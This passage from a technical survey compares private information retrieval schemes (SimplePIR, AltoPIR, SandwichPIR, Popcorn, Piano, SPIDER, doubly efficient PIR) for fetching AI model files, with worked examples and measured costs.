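Hintless schemes leave the hint on the server, but the data derived from it also grows in proportion to record size. AltoPIR's packing matrix has 8,192 rows of 4-byte numbers and one column for each byte of a record, so it takes 32,768 × R bytes, eight times the estimate for the hint. For 32 KB records this is 1 GB, the size Kim reports. The table gives the results of both formulas for the three catalogues.

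| Catalogue | Database | SimplePIR hint, kept by each client | AltoPIR packing matrix, kept by the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 4 GB | 128 MB | 1 GB |
| Adapters | 1 TB | 410 GB | 3.3 TB |
| Checkpoints | 16 TB | 66 TB | 524 TB |

At 100 megabits per second, a client would need nine hours to download the adapter hint and 22 hours to download the whole adapter catalogue. The checkpoint hint is four times as large as the checkpoint catalogue, so downloading the whole catalogue always transfers less data.

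A square matrix would reduce the adapter hint to about 4 GB, but each adapter would span 100 columns. Since a SimplePIR query selects one column, the client would have to send 100 queries. It would upload 400 MB and download 400 MB, and the server would process 100 TB of data instead of 1 TB.

Packing also takes more computation as records get longer. For each byte of a record, AltoPIR's scan performs N multiplications and its packing step performs 8,192. On the hardware, each multiplication takes four 8-bit products in the scan and 16 in packing. Packing therefore needs a quarter as many 8-bit products as the scan for the latents, three times as many for the adapters, and 33 times as many for the checkpoints.

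Designs of this type therefore suit catalogues with many short records. Spiral suits a few thousand long files better because its keys don't grow with the length of a record, although its server has to store the database in the larger NTT form. The two-server XOR scheme needs no preprocessing.

### Popcorn

*Scalable and private media consumption with Popcorn* (Gupta, Crooks and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of private retrieval on files of this size. Popcorn is a film service modelled on Netflix, with 8,192 films averaging 90 minutes. At 4 megabits per second, a 90-minute film takes up 2.7 GB.

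Its design removes one obstacle to using two servers, because a company that sells its catalogue no longer has to give an outside organisation a usable copy. The company encrypts each film with a separate key and gives only the encrypted films to two independent operators. A viewer fetches the film from the operators with the XOR scheme and the key from the company with a single-server scheme. The single-server scheme is slower, but it processes only the keys, which total 128 KB, and retrieving one takes three seconds of processor time. The same arrangement would work for adapters that a company sells.

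Popcorn also shares each read of the library among many viewers. Its servers divide each film into segments that roughly double in length, starting with about nine seconds, so the last segment covers about half the film. For each segment, they read through that part of all 8,192 films repeatedly, and each pass answers every query that arrived during the previous one. The first segment's pass has to be short because a viewer waits only 15 seconds for a film to start. Passes for later segments can take much longer and collect many more queries, since a viewer doesn't need those segments right away. With 10,000 simultaneous viewers, the storage bandwidth per viewer fell from about 63 gigabits per second to 53 megabits per second.

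Each film used twice as much network traffic as ordinary delivery and 36 minutes of processor time, 1,080 times as much as ordinary delivery. Gupta and colleagues put the cost at 6.2 cents per film, 3.87 times the 1.6 cents for ordinary delivery. The cost per film rises to 12 cents with 1,000 viewers and to $78 with only one, because the machines are then mostly idle.

The ratio also depends heavily on the price of bandwidth, which Popcorn sets at $0.006 per GB. Menon and Wu used $0.09 when they estimated the cost of streaming a 2 GB film from a library of 16,384 with SpiralStreamPack. The viewer would upload 30 MB and download 2.5 GB, and the server would use 5.6 hours of processor time. They estimated the total at 1.9 times the cost of ordinary delivery. The same estimate comes to about ten times the ordinary cost at Popcorn's bandwidth price, and Popcorn would cost only about twice as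 much as ordinary delivery at Menon and Wu's. Their estimate also counts only the processor time a query uses, whereas Popcorn's includes idle machines.

Popcorn can't let viewers skip ahead, because the pattern of skips could reveal the film. This restriction wouldn't matter for model files, which a client downloads in full. However, Popcorn's large batches depend on viewers taking 90 minutes to watch a film. At 100 megabits per second, downloading a checkpoint from two servers takes 43 minutes, so the servers have time to collect queries for its later parts. An adapter takes 16 seconds, so the servers could form large batches only if many requests arrived at almost the same time or users agreed to wait.

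## How fast hardware can scan the whole database

Popcorn's servers read each film once for many viewers because their storage was too slow to read it again for each one. Read speed also limits databases held in memory. On one processor core, Menon and Wu's YPIR scans a 32 GB database at 83% of the core's memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which the core can read data from memory. Since the server has to read every record, even infinitely fast arithmetic would make that query only about 20% faster.

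### One multiplication for each byte

In SimplePIR's scan, the server multiplies each byte of the database by one number from the query and adds the product to a running sum. Keeping recently used data in the processor's small, fast cache doesn't avoid reads from slow memory here, because the server uses each byte only once per query, and by the next query the rest of the database has pushed that byte out of the cache.

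Modern chips can do far more arithmetic than one query needs. *VIPIR* (Kim, Gouert and colleagues, 2026) tested an H100 NVL, a graphics processor (GPU) that reads its memory at about 3.5 TB per second. It can perform up to 1,670 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, or about 480 for every byte it reads. One query needs about eight operations per byte, so more than 98% of that capacity goes unused.

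Faster memory speeds up a single query far more than faster arithmetic does. The H100 reads memory about 240 times as fast as the core Menon and Wu used. With the VIPIR software, it answers one query to a 64 GB database in about 33 milliseconds, of which reading the 64 GB takes 19.7.

### One read for many clients

The server can use the spare capacity to answer other clients' queries. In the earlier SimplePIR example, the database was a square with 7 and 12 in the first row and 5 and 9 in the second, and the client's encrypted query was 682 and 169. Suppose a second client wants the first column. With the secret 417 and the errors 1 and −1, its query is 248 and 361. The server multiplies each row by each query and keeps the last three digits of each result.

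| Database row | First client (682, 169) | Second client (248, 361) |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 12 | 6,802, which becomes 802 | 6,068, which becomes 68 |
| 5, 9 | 4,931, which becomes 931 | 4,489, which becomes 489 |

The server reads the 7 from memory once and multiplies it by both 682 and 248. The first client gets the same answer as before, and the second decodes 68 and 489 to 7 and 5. For one client, the server multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers. In cross-client batching, it places many clients' queries side by side to form a second matrix and multiplies the two matrices. Batching doesn't change any client's messages, and Kim points out that it reveals nothing new, since the server already sees which requests arrive together.

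When a server batches queries from 100 clients, it reads the database once instead of 100 times, but it still has to do every client's multiplications. Batching stops helping once the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, which happens quickly on an ordinary processor. In Kim's test, answering eight YPIR clients together raised throughput by a factor of only 1.72.

### Splitting numbers into bytes

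GPUs have units called tensor cores that multiply matrices of small integers quickly. The H100 performs 1,670 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers but only 30 trillion on 32-bit ones. Database entries can be 8-bit integers, but SimplePIR's encrypted query consists of 32-bit numbers. The server therefore splits each number in the query into four bytes and multiplies the bytes separately.

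In the example, 682 = 170 + 2 × 256, so its low byte is 170 and its high byte is 2. The number 169 fits in one byte, so its high byte is 0. For the first row, the server computes one sum for each byte position:

- Low bytes: 7 × 170 + 12 × 169 = 3,218.
- High bytes: 7 × 2 + 12 × 0 = 14.

Adding them back with the right weight gives 3,218 + 14 × 256 = 6,802, the same as before. A 32-bit number has four bytes, with weights 1, 2^8, 2^16 and 2^24, so each multiplication becomes four.

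Tensor cores made VIPIR's scan of a 64 GB database about four times faster when it answered 32 queries together. This is less than the 14-fold gain expected from doing four times as many multiplications at 56 times the speed.

### SandwichPIR

Sabhnani and Wu designed SandwichPIR, a hintless single-server scheme, so that nearly all the server's work consists of 8-bit matrix products. The table gives their measurements.

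| Database | GPUs | Queries answered together | Total time | Time per query | Effective throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 1 | 1 | 8.2 ms | 8.2 ms | 488 GB/s |
| 4 GB | 1 | 128 | 21.0 ms | 0.16 ms | 24 TB/s |
| 256 GB | 8 | 128 | 119 ms | 0.93 ms | 270 TB/s |

For the 4 GB database, the one that matches the latent catalogue, Sabhnani and Wu report that a single query runs 88 times as fast as with the best processor-based protocol that needs no advance communication. A batch of 128 queries takes 2.6 times as long as one query, which raises throughput 50-fold.

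The 24 TB per second is about seven times what an H100 can read from memory, although Sabhnani and Wu used a different GPU, an Nvidia L40S. The figure is so high because effective throughput is the size of the database multiplied by the number of queries, divided by the time taken. The GPU reads 4 GB in 21 milliseconds, or about 200 GB per second, but the calculation counts those 4 GB once for each of the 128 clients. The GPU reads memory more slowly than it does for a single query, because arithmetic now limits its speed.

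Sabhnani and Wu's demonstration serves the text of English Wikipedia. A client retrieves an article over broadband in an estimated time of less than 200 milliseconds. One GPU handles more than 2,500 queries per second by answering 64 at a time, and the computing costs $0.20 per million queries.

That price excludes the cost of sending the replies. Each reply is 448 KB, so a million total about 459 GB. At the $0.09 per GB that Menon and Wu used for their film estimate, sending them would cost about $41, or about 200 times as much as computing them. Even at Popcorn's price of $0.006 per GB, sending them would cost almost $3.

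Communication also takes up most of a phone user's wait. Each latent requires exchanging 688 KB, of which the phone uploads 576 KB. At the mobile speeds that Li and colleagues used, the upload takes 0.57 seconds, about 70 times as long as the server needs to answer the query. A GPU answering full batches of latent queries would need to receive about 29 gigabits per second.

### Comparing the speedups

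Four other recent systems also use cross-client batching. Kim's AltoPIR runs on ordinary server processors. VIPIR and GPIR, which Ji, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPIR*, run on GPUs. IVE is a chip design that Kim and colleagues have simulated but not built. The table shows the throughput of all five systems with batching and the speedup over a rival system.

| System | Hardware | Database | Queries per second | Speedup |
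|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandwichPIR | one L40S GPU | 4 GB | 6,100 | 88 times the best processor-based protocol (single queries) |
| AltoPIR | one 16-core processor | 8 GB | 492 | 42.6 times ReinsPIRe |
| GPIR | one RTX 5090 GPU | 4 GB | 264 | 176 times PIRonGPU |
| VIPIR | one H100 NVL GPU | 64 GB | 207 | 830 times ShiftPIR |
| IVE | one simulated chip | 4 GB | 2,350 | 688 times a 32-core processor (average for 2–8 GB) |

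The speedups can't be ranked because each is measured against a different baseline. All except SandwichPIR's also come from comparing a system that shares each read among clients with one that does not, so part of the gain depends on having enough clients.

Much of AltoPIR's speed advantage depends on parallel hardware and answering several queries at once. It has 24 times the throughput of ReinsPIRe on a 1 GB database and 50 times on 16 GB. ReinsPIRe, a 2026 scheme by InsPIRe's designers, was the fastest earlier hintless scheme that Kim tested. When AltoPIR answers one query at a time and each scheme runs on one core, AltoPIR is only 1.3 to 2.3 times as fast as the best earlier scheme.

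GPIR's highest reported speedup is 297-fold over PIRonGPU, measured as throughput on a 4 GB database. GPIR answers single queries 46 times as fast as PIRonGPU, batching multiplies its throughput by another 3.8, and a second GPU multiplies it by another 1.7. Ji and colleagues also wrote a more demanding baseline that batches queries on a GPU, and GPIR with two GPUs is 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as that.

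VIPIR's comparison with ShiftPIR reflects differences in hardware as well as batching. ShiftPIR's developers measured its performance on an RTX 4090, and ShiftPIR loads large databases into the GPU piece by piece for every query. Kim and colleagues also compared IVE, a simulated chip, with a GPU that batches queries, and IVE's advantage fell to at most 18.7 times. SandwichPIR now answers more queries per second on an existing GPU than IVE does in simulation, although SandwichPIR's messages are larger.

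GPUs also speed up two-server schemes. *GPU-based Private Information Retrieval for On-Device Machine Learning Inference* (Lam, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 20 times the throughput of an optimised CPU version when fetching embeddings.

### Matrix units in ordinary processors

AltoPIR uses the same cryptographic scheme as SandwichPIR but runs it on AMX, a matrix unit that Intel builds into each core of its recent server processors. AMX multiplies 8-bit integers at up to eight times the rate of the core's other instructions. It reaches full speed only when the numbers are already in the core's smallest cache. If they come from main memory, it runs at 6% of its peak.

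A batch of 128 queries to a 1 GB database contains 16 MB of query data, eight times what a core's 2 MB cache can hold. But the server multiplies each record only by the matching entry in each query, so AltoPIR works through the records in blocks of 2,048. For each block, it keeps the corresponding 1 MB of query entries in the cache and reads the block's records once for the whole batch.

Transferring SandwichPIR's method directly to the processor kept AMX busy only 22% of the time, and AltoPIR raised this to 43%. Much of AltoPIR's advantage over ReinsPIRe doesn't depend on AMX. With AMX switched off, AltoPIR was still 4.8 times as fast on 1 GB and 8.1 times as fast on 8 GB. Switching AMX on multiplied its speed by about five.

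SandwichPIR on an Nvidia A30 GPU was 2.9 to 5.1 times as fast as AltoPIR. However, the A30 has 24 GB of memory, so it could not hold the 32 GB and 64 GB databases that AltoPIR served.

Because AltoPIR's clients store no hint, database changes affect only the server. Updating the server's precomputed data takes 2.6 seconds after a single record change and about 3.5 seconds after 64 changes. During the update, the server answers from the old version.

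### Work that clients cannot share

Batching saves memory reads only when clients use the same data. In ring-based schemes such as the one GPIR runs, clients share the database during the first selection, but the server then needs each client's own keys to expand the query and that client's encrypted bits to halve the candidates. For 32 clients, the first halving round on a 2 GB database creates about 5 GB of temporary data, while the RTX 5090's cache holds 96 MB. GPIR reduces the resulting memory traffic by merging several steps into one program, which keeps temporary results on the chip.

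VIPIR's results show how much this per-client work can matter. Its hybrid scheme scans the database as SimplePIR does, then packs the results into ring ciphertexts and halves them. In batches of 32, it answers 245 queries per second on a 1 GB database and 207 on a 64 GB one. Throughput falls by only 15% when the database is 64 times as large, so per-client work takes nearly all the time on the smaller databases.

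SandwichPIR and AltoPIR avoid much of this because every client's keys multiply the same precomputed packing matrix, so batching speeds up packing too. Kim calculates that on a 1 GB database, AltoPIR would still have 3.7 times the throughput of the best of the other schemes even if they could read the database instantly.

### Databases larger than the accelerator's memory

Ring-based schemes need the most GPU memory for a given database, because they store it in NTT form, which makes it about four times as large. With GPIR, an RTX 5090 with 32 GB of memory can hold less than 8 GB of database. VIPIR's hybrid scheme stores the database as plain bytes, so an H100 with 94 GB of memory can hold 64 GB of database.

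An operator can divide a larger database among several GPUs, which exchange relatively little data. VIPIR ran about twice as fast on two H100s as on one, and GPIR ran 3.76 times as fast on four. In SandwichPIR's largest test, each of the eight GPUs held 32 GB of the database. At 32 GB per GPU, the adapter catalogue would need about 31 GPUs and the checkpoint catalogue 500. These counts exclude the packing matrices, which are even larger for records this long.

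A server's main memory can hold several terabytes, but a GPU reads it slowly. In Ji and colleagues' machine, the GPU can read main memory at 64 GB per second and its own memory at 1,790 GB per second. Larger batches can make up for slower memory, since each byte read then serves more clients. IVE does this for databases of up to 128 GB, which it keeps in cheaper memory with a quarter of the bandwidth of its fast memory. It reaches full throughput with 128 queries per batch, compared with 64 when the database fits in the fast memory.

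Reading from disk is even slower. INSPIRE, a 2022 design unrelated to InsPIRe, puts processing chips inside solid-state drives so the data doesn't have to leave them. It answers one query to a 288 GB database in 36 seconds, a rate of 8 GB per second. At that rate, a query would take about two minutes for the adapters and 33 minutes for the checkpoints. In simulation, 16 IVE systems that keep the 288 GB database in memory answer a whole batch of queries in 0.24 seconds.

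### Low traffic and waiting time

Clients would have to send about 6,100 latent queries per second, or more than 500 million a day, to keep one GPU supplied with full batches. At ten queries per second, each query would usually arrive while the GPU was idle, and the server would answer it alone in 8.2 milliseconds. The operator would then be paying for a mostly idle GPU. The Wikipedia estimate of $0.20 per million queries implies a GPU price of about $1.80 per hour. At that price, a GPU answering one query per second would cost $500 per million queries.

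A server can create larger batches by making clients wait. IVE's scheduler collects queries for about as long as one read of the database takes, which keeps the average delay below twice that of answering a query alone. For a 16 GB database, batching gives faster responses than answering each query immediately only above 9.5 queries per second. With batching, IVE can handle up to 420 queries per second within the same limit on delay.

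AltoPIR has no waiting period. When it finishes a batch, it processes all the queries that arrived during that time as the next batch, so batches grow only when traffic does. On a 1 GB database with 250 randomly timed queries per second, it answered 99% of them within about 30 milliseconds. ReinsPIRe could handle at most 83 queries per second, and it reached that rate only with batches of 64 queries, which took 769 milliseconds per batch.

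Batches fill more easily with larger databases because each pass takes longer. At just one request per second, 100 clients could share each 100-second pass over the adapter catalogue. But a client whose request arrives just after a pass begins waits 100 seconds for the next pass to start and another 100 seconds for it to finish.

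## Preprocessing that lets a server read only part of its database

Batching spreads the work of a scan over many clients, but the server still scans the whole database. The proof that it must do so assumes that the servers store only the database, and it counts everything they read for a query, even in advance. A server can therefore reduce its work per query by reading everything once and spreading that work over many later queries from the same client, or by storing something other than the database. SimplePIR's hint doesn't reduce the work in either way, because its server still scans the whole database for each query.

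### Preparing with one server and querying another

*Private Information Retrieval with Sublinear Online Time* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2020) splits the protocol into an offline phase, before the client knows which record it wants, and a fast online phase. The simplest version uses two non-colluding servers. In the offline phase, the client randomly divides the N record numbers into √N sets of √N numbers each and sends the sets to the first server, which returns the XOR of the records in each set. With the four example records, the sets might be {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and the server would return 0111 ⊕ 1001 = 1110 and 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001.

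Later, the client wants record 2. It takes the set {2, 3}, removes 2 and sends {3} to the second server, which returns 0101. The client XORs this with the stored value to get 1001 ⊕ 0101 = 1100, or 12. The second server has read only one of the four records. In a database of N records, it reads √N − 1.

If the client always removed the number it wanted, the second server would learn that the client didn't want any of the records in the query. The client therefore removes a different member with probability (√N − 1)/N. In the example this is 1/4, so the client sends {2} a quarter of the time. It sends {1}, {3} and {4} with probability 1/4 each, because record 2's partner was random. The second server sees the same distribution whichever record the client wants. In a larger set, removing the wrong member makes the client recover the wrong record. This would happen in about 0.3% of queries for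 the latent catalogue, and the client can make the probability of failure negligible by running several copies of the protocol in parallel.

The client uses each set only once. To replace it, the client asks the first server for the XOR of √N − 1 random records and XORs in the record it has just fetched. Neither server has to scan the database again or store anything extra.

Later two-server systems reduce how much the client has to download and store. *Client-Efficient Online-Offline Private Information Retrieval* presents Pirex, which fetches a 4 KB record from a 1 TB database in 55 milliseconds, compared with 9 to 30 seconds for earlier schemes. *Two-Server Offline/Online Private Information Retrieval With Small Client Storage* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the client store its hints on the servers.

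Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan also adapted their protocol to a single server. The client encrypts its offline request, and the server computes the XORs without seeing the sets. But each offline phase then supports only one query, so the server does as much work as before, only earlier, perhaps overnight.

### Piano

Piano, by Zhou, Park and colleagues (2023), supports many queries with one server and no homomorphic encryption, because the client computes the XOR of each set itself. The client downloads the whole database once as a stream, adds each record to the XOR of every set that contains it, and discards the record. The server sends every client the same stream, so it learns nothing about the sets.

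Morel (2025), in *Enhancing TreePIR for a Single-Server Setting via Resampling*, sets out the steps.

1. The client divides the database into √N chunks of √N records. It creates many random sets, each with one record from every chunk. For each set, it stores the XOR of the records and a short key that generates the set.
2. During the same download, it keeps a few individual records from each chunk as replacements. It also prepares a few spare sets for each chunk.
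3. To fetch a record, the client finds a stored set that contains it. It swaps the wanted record's number for that of a replacement from the same chunk and sends the changed set to the server.
4. The server returns the XOR of the records in the changed set.
5. The client XORs this answer with the stored value and the replacement, which leaves the wanted record.
6. The client discards the used set. It takes a spare set for that chunk, puts the wanted record in place of the spare set's own member and corrects the stored XOR.

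In the example, the chunks are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the client has stored 1001 for the set {2, 3}. It wants record 2 and has record 1, which is 0111, as a replacement. It sends {1, 3}, and the server returns 0111 ⊕ 0101 = 0010. The client computes 1001 ⊕ 0111 ⊕ 0010 = 1100, which is 12.

The server always receives one random number from each chunk, whichever record the client wants. Step 6 keeps this true for later queries. If the client only discarded used sets, records it had already fetched would become rarer in the remaining sets, and the server could gradually detect which ones were missing.

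Piano assumes only that one-way functions exist. Its initial download is as long as the database, so it doesn't need the public-key encryption that single-server PIR normally requires.

### What the initial download costs

For the latent catalogue, √N is about 362, so the server reads 362 latents (11 MB) per query. At 10 GB per second, this takes about a millisecond, compared with 0.4 seconds for the full 4 GB. The client uploads about 400 bytes and downloads 32 KB, the size of one latent, so the expansion factor is 1.

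The client must store many sets because each contains a given record with probability only 1/√N. About 10,000 sets are enough to keep the chance that none contains the wanted latent below 2^−40, the failure rate SimplePIR allows. The table applies the same calculation to all three catalogues but leaves out the replacements and spare sets, which take up additional space.

| Catalogue | Initial download | XORs stored by the client | Records read per query |
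|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 4 GB | 313 MB | 362 of 131,072 |
| Adapters | 1 TB | 276 GB | 100 of 10,000 |
| Checkpoints | 16 TB | 14 TB | 32 of 1,000 |

With only 1,000 checkpoints, the client would store almost as much as the whole catalogue.

The initial download also makes Piano pointless for a client that wants only one latent, because that latent arrives during those six minutes and the client could keep it. Ishai, Shi and Wichs (2024) note in *PIR with Client-Side Preprocessing* that the preparation can be counted as part of the first query, which then requires as much communication as downloading the whole database. Piano helps a client that will make many queries and can download 4 GB but can't store it.

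When the sets run out, the client needs another pass over the database. If each pass supports √N queries, the client downloads an average of 11 MB per latent, about 17 times the 688 KB exchanged in Sabhnani and Wu's system. A pass would have to support about 6,400 queries before the client used less communication than with their system.

Piano comes close to a known limit, so there is little room to improve on it with similar tools. Ishai and colleagues proved that, for a database of n bits, if privacy has to hold against unlimited computing power, a client that stores less than t/2 bits cannot make t queries in a row with less than n/2 bits of total communication. They found a similar barrier for computational privacy when the client's messages don't depend on the server's answers. A scheme that beat this barrier would yield a kind of hard problem that cryptographers cannot build from one-way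 functions by standard methods.

### Smaller answers or smaller stores

Piano has only a few replacements and spare sets for each chunk, so a run of queries to one chunk can use them up. *Simple and Practical Amortized Sublinear Private Information Retrieval using Dummy Subsets* (Ren, Mughees and Sun, 2024) removes this restriction. In its scheme, each set covers just over half the chunks. The client removes the wanted record from a set and makes up a dummy set that covers the remaining chunks, including the one that holds the wanted record. The server can't tell which set is real. It returns the XOR of the records in each set, so the client receives two records' worth of data.

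Ren and colleagues report averages of 47 KB of communication and 4.5 milliseconds of computation per query on a database of 2^28 records of 32 bytes each. The communication average includes a share of the initial 8 GB download, so a client must make at least 180,000 queries to bring it down to 47 KB.

Other schemes shorten the query, which helps with tiny records but not with latents. In TreePIR, a two-server scheme, the client sends a few keys that generate the set with one member missing. The keys don't reveal which chunk the missing member belongs to, so the server computes an answer for each possibility and returns all √N answers. For the latents, that would add 11 MB of download to save a few hundred bytes of upload. Morel's single-server version has the same drawback. A scheme by Shi and colleagues, which Morel also describes, returns N^(1/4) answers, or about 600 KB for a latent.

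Wang and Ren (2024) reduce the client's storage to within a constant factor of the minimum. Their client puts each record number in a table once, which requires about 2√N stored XORs. For the latents, this is about 23 MB instead of 313 MB. But the client must download every other record in the set it uses, about 11 MB per query, so that it can add those records back to its table.

### SPIDER

*SPIDER* (Dvir, Hale and colleagues, 2026) avoids chunks, replacements and dummy sets by letting a record appear in a set more than once. Each hint is a random multiset, an unordered collection that allows repeats. The client removes one copy of the wanted record's number and sends the rest.

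In the four-record example with two members per multiset, a client that wants record 2 can use {1, 2}, {2, 2}, {2, 3} or {2, 4}. It chooses one with equal probability, removes one 2 and sends the remaining number, so the server is equally likely to receive 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the hint is {2, 2}, its stored XOR is 0000 and the server returns record 2 itself. Unlike the protocol of Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, this method never produces the wrong record.

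The client must choose each multiset with equal probability. If it drew the two members one after the other, it could get {2, 3} in two orders but {2, 2} in only one. The server would then see a 2 less often when the client wanted record 2, which would leak information.

In the baseSPIDER version, the server returns a single XOR, the same length as one record. The client needs a new pass over the database after √N queries. For the latent catalogue, the client must store at least 8,500 hints, or about 267 MB, according to Dvir and colleagues' formula.

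The full version works with an ordinary server that doesn't support PIR. The client requests each of the remaining √N − 1 records separately and computes the XOR itself. For a latent, it makes 361 downloads totalling 11 MB, the same average as with baseSPIDER. The client can build new hints from these records, so it doesn't need another full pass. A user could fetch items privately from an existing file host without its cooperation, provided the host tolerated the extra traffic.

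The privacy proof is complete for one query. After each query, the client puts the record it retrieved into another randomly chosen hint, much as Piano's client does with a spare set. Dvir and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that this leaves the remaining hints evenly distributed over a series of queries.

### When the catalogue changes

A stored XOR is correct only for the version of the catalogue the client downloaded, and Dvir and colleagues require a fixed database. If an operator replaced 1% of the latents and a client kept its old hints, about 97% of the client's queries would return corrupted data, because each answer combines hundreds of records.

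When a record changes, the client can update its hints without rebuilding them all. The server publishes the XOR of the record's old and new versions, and the client XORs this value into every hint that includes the record. In Plinko, a related scheme, the client can calculate which hints include a given record instead of checking them all, as the *Plinko PIR tutorial* (2025) explains.

But each latent is in about 28 of the client's 10,000 sets, so the client needs the update for practically every changed latent, including those it will never fetch. Replacing 1% of the catalogue would require each client to download 41 MB, as much communication as 60 queries to Sabhnani and Wu's system.

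A new latent isn't in any stored set, so a client can't fetch it privately until the client updates its hints. The operator could collect new latents into another chunk, and each client could add one random member of that chunk to each of its sets, but every client would then have to download every new latent. The operator could instead put new latents in a small separate database with its own PIR scheme. Clients would have to query both databases every time, since querying only one would reveal whether the latent they wanted was new.

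### Preprocessing once for every client

In doubly efficient PIR, the server preprocesses the database once, and the result serves every client. Clients download and store nothing in advance.

Beimel, Ishai and Malkin proved that if the servers store b preprocessed bits, answering a query takes time of at least order n/b, where n is the length of the database in bits. This bound is weak, since it would allow servers that store n extra bits to answer in constant time, and known schemes are far from that. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan calculated that to answer in time n^0.6 with Beimel and colleagues' own two-server scheme, the servers need to store n^3.2 bits. For a database of 2^20 bits (128 KB), they would need to store 2^64 bits, or about two exabytes.

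In 2023, Lin, Mook and Wichs built the first single-server scheme of this kind from a standard assumption, ring LWE. Okada, Player and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Doubly-Efficient Private Information Retrieval*, explain that it treats the database as a polynomial whose inputs are the parts of an index. For the four example records, let the index consist of two bits, a and b. The polynomial

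f(a, b) = 7 − 2a + 5b − ab

gives 7 for (0, 0), 12 for (0, 1), 5 for (1, 0) and 9 for (1, 1). To request the second record, the client sends encryptions of 0 and 1. Lin, Mook and Wichs use a form of encryption in which the server can put the ciphertexts directly into the polynomial, and the result is an encryption of 12.

Evaluating the polynomial in the usual way takes about one step per record. With a table of the polynomial's values for all possible inputs, the server could look up the result instead, but there are far too many possible ciphertexts. A data structure that Kedlaya and Umans published in 2011 replaces this table with many small ones, each storing only remainders after division by a small prime.

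Suppose the server needs f(2, 8) and knows that the result lies between 0 and 34. It has a 25-entry table for the prime 5 and a 49-entry table for the prime 7. Dividing 8 by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, so the server looks up (2, 3) in the first table and finds 2. Dividing 8 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so it looks up (2, 1) in the second and finds 6. The only number from 0 to 34 that leaves remainders of 2 and 6 is 27, which is f(2, 8). Real ciphertexts are much larger, so the server needs many more tables.

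### From 733 terabytes to 171 gigabytes

For a database of about a million records, Okada and colleagues estimate that a naive implementation would store at least 10^78 numbers. They reduced this to about 5.3 × 10^11, but answering one query still took 2.5 × 10^12 lookups, more than two million for each record in the database. The number of lookups grows very slowly with the size of the database, but at this size a plain scan takes far less computation.

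*Towards Making Doubly-Efficient PIR Practical* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for 2^23 records (about 8.4 million), the best earlier scheme needs 733 TB of server storage, or about 87 MB per record, and more than 2^37 reads per query. The paper's scheme reduces the storage to 171 GB, or about 20 KB per record.

Their scheme answers 5,461 queries together in 112 seconds, an average of 21 milliseconds each. The batch takes 2^24 reads, twice the number of records in the database, so the server reads less than the whole database per query only when the reads are averaged over a large batch. Okada and colleagues' scheme forms such batches by packing many indices into one client's encrypted query. If the 112-second batch is formed the same way, a client that wants a single record has to wait for the whole computation.

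A server can use much less storage if it prepares the database separately for each client. In *Doubly-Efficient Secret-Key PIR with Low Storage Overhead*, Chen, Ishai and colleagues (2026) propose schemes in which the stored version of the database depends on a client's secret key and, for some parameters, is barely larger than the database itself. But a public catalogue of latents with a thousand clients would need a thousand versions, which would take up at least 4 TB in total.

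### One extra bit of storage

The storage problem is largely solved when there are several non-colluding servers. In November 2026, Henzinger and Ragavan presented schemes in which each server stores n + 1 bits in place of the original n-bit database.

Matching-vector schemes have such long queries that a server could not store the answer to every possible one. For a database of n records, Henzinger and Ragavan shorten the queries to about log n bits, so there are only about n possible queries. Each server then keeps a table with one entry for each possible query.

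In the smallest case of the two-server protocol, the database has four records, such as 7, 12, 5 and 9. Each entry in server A's table is one record minus the other three, so the first entry is 7 − 12 − 5 − 9 = −19. Server B reverses the signs of the last three records and then does the same calculation.

| Position | Record | Server A stores | Server B stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 7 | −19 | 33 |
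| 01 | 12 | −9 | −5 |
| 10 | 5 | −23 | 9 |
| 11 | 9 | −15 | 1 |

The client wants the record at position 01. It picks a random position, say 10, and sends it to server A. It sends server B the XOR of the two positions, 10 ⊕ 01 = 11. Each server sees a uniformly random position. Server A looks up −23 and server B looks up 1. The client reverses the sign of A's answer, adds B's and halves the total: (23 + 1)/2 = 12. Written out in terms of the records, the sum is

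(−5 + 7 + 12 + 9) + (−9 − 7 + 12 + 5) = 24,

in which everything except the 12s cancels. The client knows which signs to reverse because they depend only on the wanted position and the random one. The real protocol works with remainders modulo a prime, which stops the entries from growing longer than the records.

In this small case, adding the two answers cancels every unwanted record. In a larger database, the sum cancels only the unwanted records whose positions differ in certain ways from that of the wanted record. To remove the rest, the client needs several entries from each server, at fixed distances from the position it queried. With 64 records, each server looks up 8 entries. With n records, the number of entries grows more slowly than n^0.82.

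Adding servers reduces this exponent. The table compares the new schemes with those Henzinger and Ragavan published earlier in 2026. All exponents are rounded up.

| Servers | Earlier scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The earlier two-server scheme matched the new one's speed, but it stored about 1.5 × √(log n) times as much data as the database contains, or nine times as much for a 4 GB database. With more servers, both speed and storage improve. The earlier scheme would need 2,161 servers to match the exponent the new scheme achieves with 11.

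The two-server protocol uses only elementary mathematics. For larger numbers of servers, Henzinger and Ragavan use modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of complex numbers, to prove that a small enough set of lookups exists. If no such set existed, some modular form would have more zeros than is possible.

### Everything the server reads, it sends

In these schemes, each server sends the client every entry it looks up, so the download size also grows with the exponents in the table. Ignoring constants, 131,072^0.82 is about 15,700. Each of the two servers would send the equivalent of 15,700 latents, or 490 MB, to deliver one 32 KB latent.

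The constant factors are favorable here. Henzinger and Ragavan give an exact count of the entries each server looks up and sends for databases of 2^d records, where d is 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and so on. The latent catalogue has 2^17 records, so the servers would have to pad it to 2^18, which doubles their storage. Each server looks up and sends 5,036 entries, or 157 MB. The client downloads about 315 MB for each latent, which takes 26 seconds at 100 megabits per second. After 13 latents, it would have downloaded as much data as the whole catalogue contains.

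Two servers using distributed point functions deliver the same latent in a little over 64 KB after a scan of about 0.2 seconds. Avoiding that scan doesn't justify sending 5,000 times as much data. With the same count, the download for one 100 MB adapter is 115 GB.

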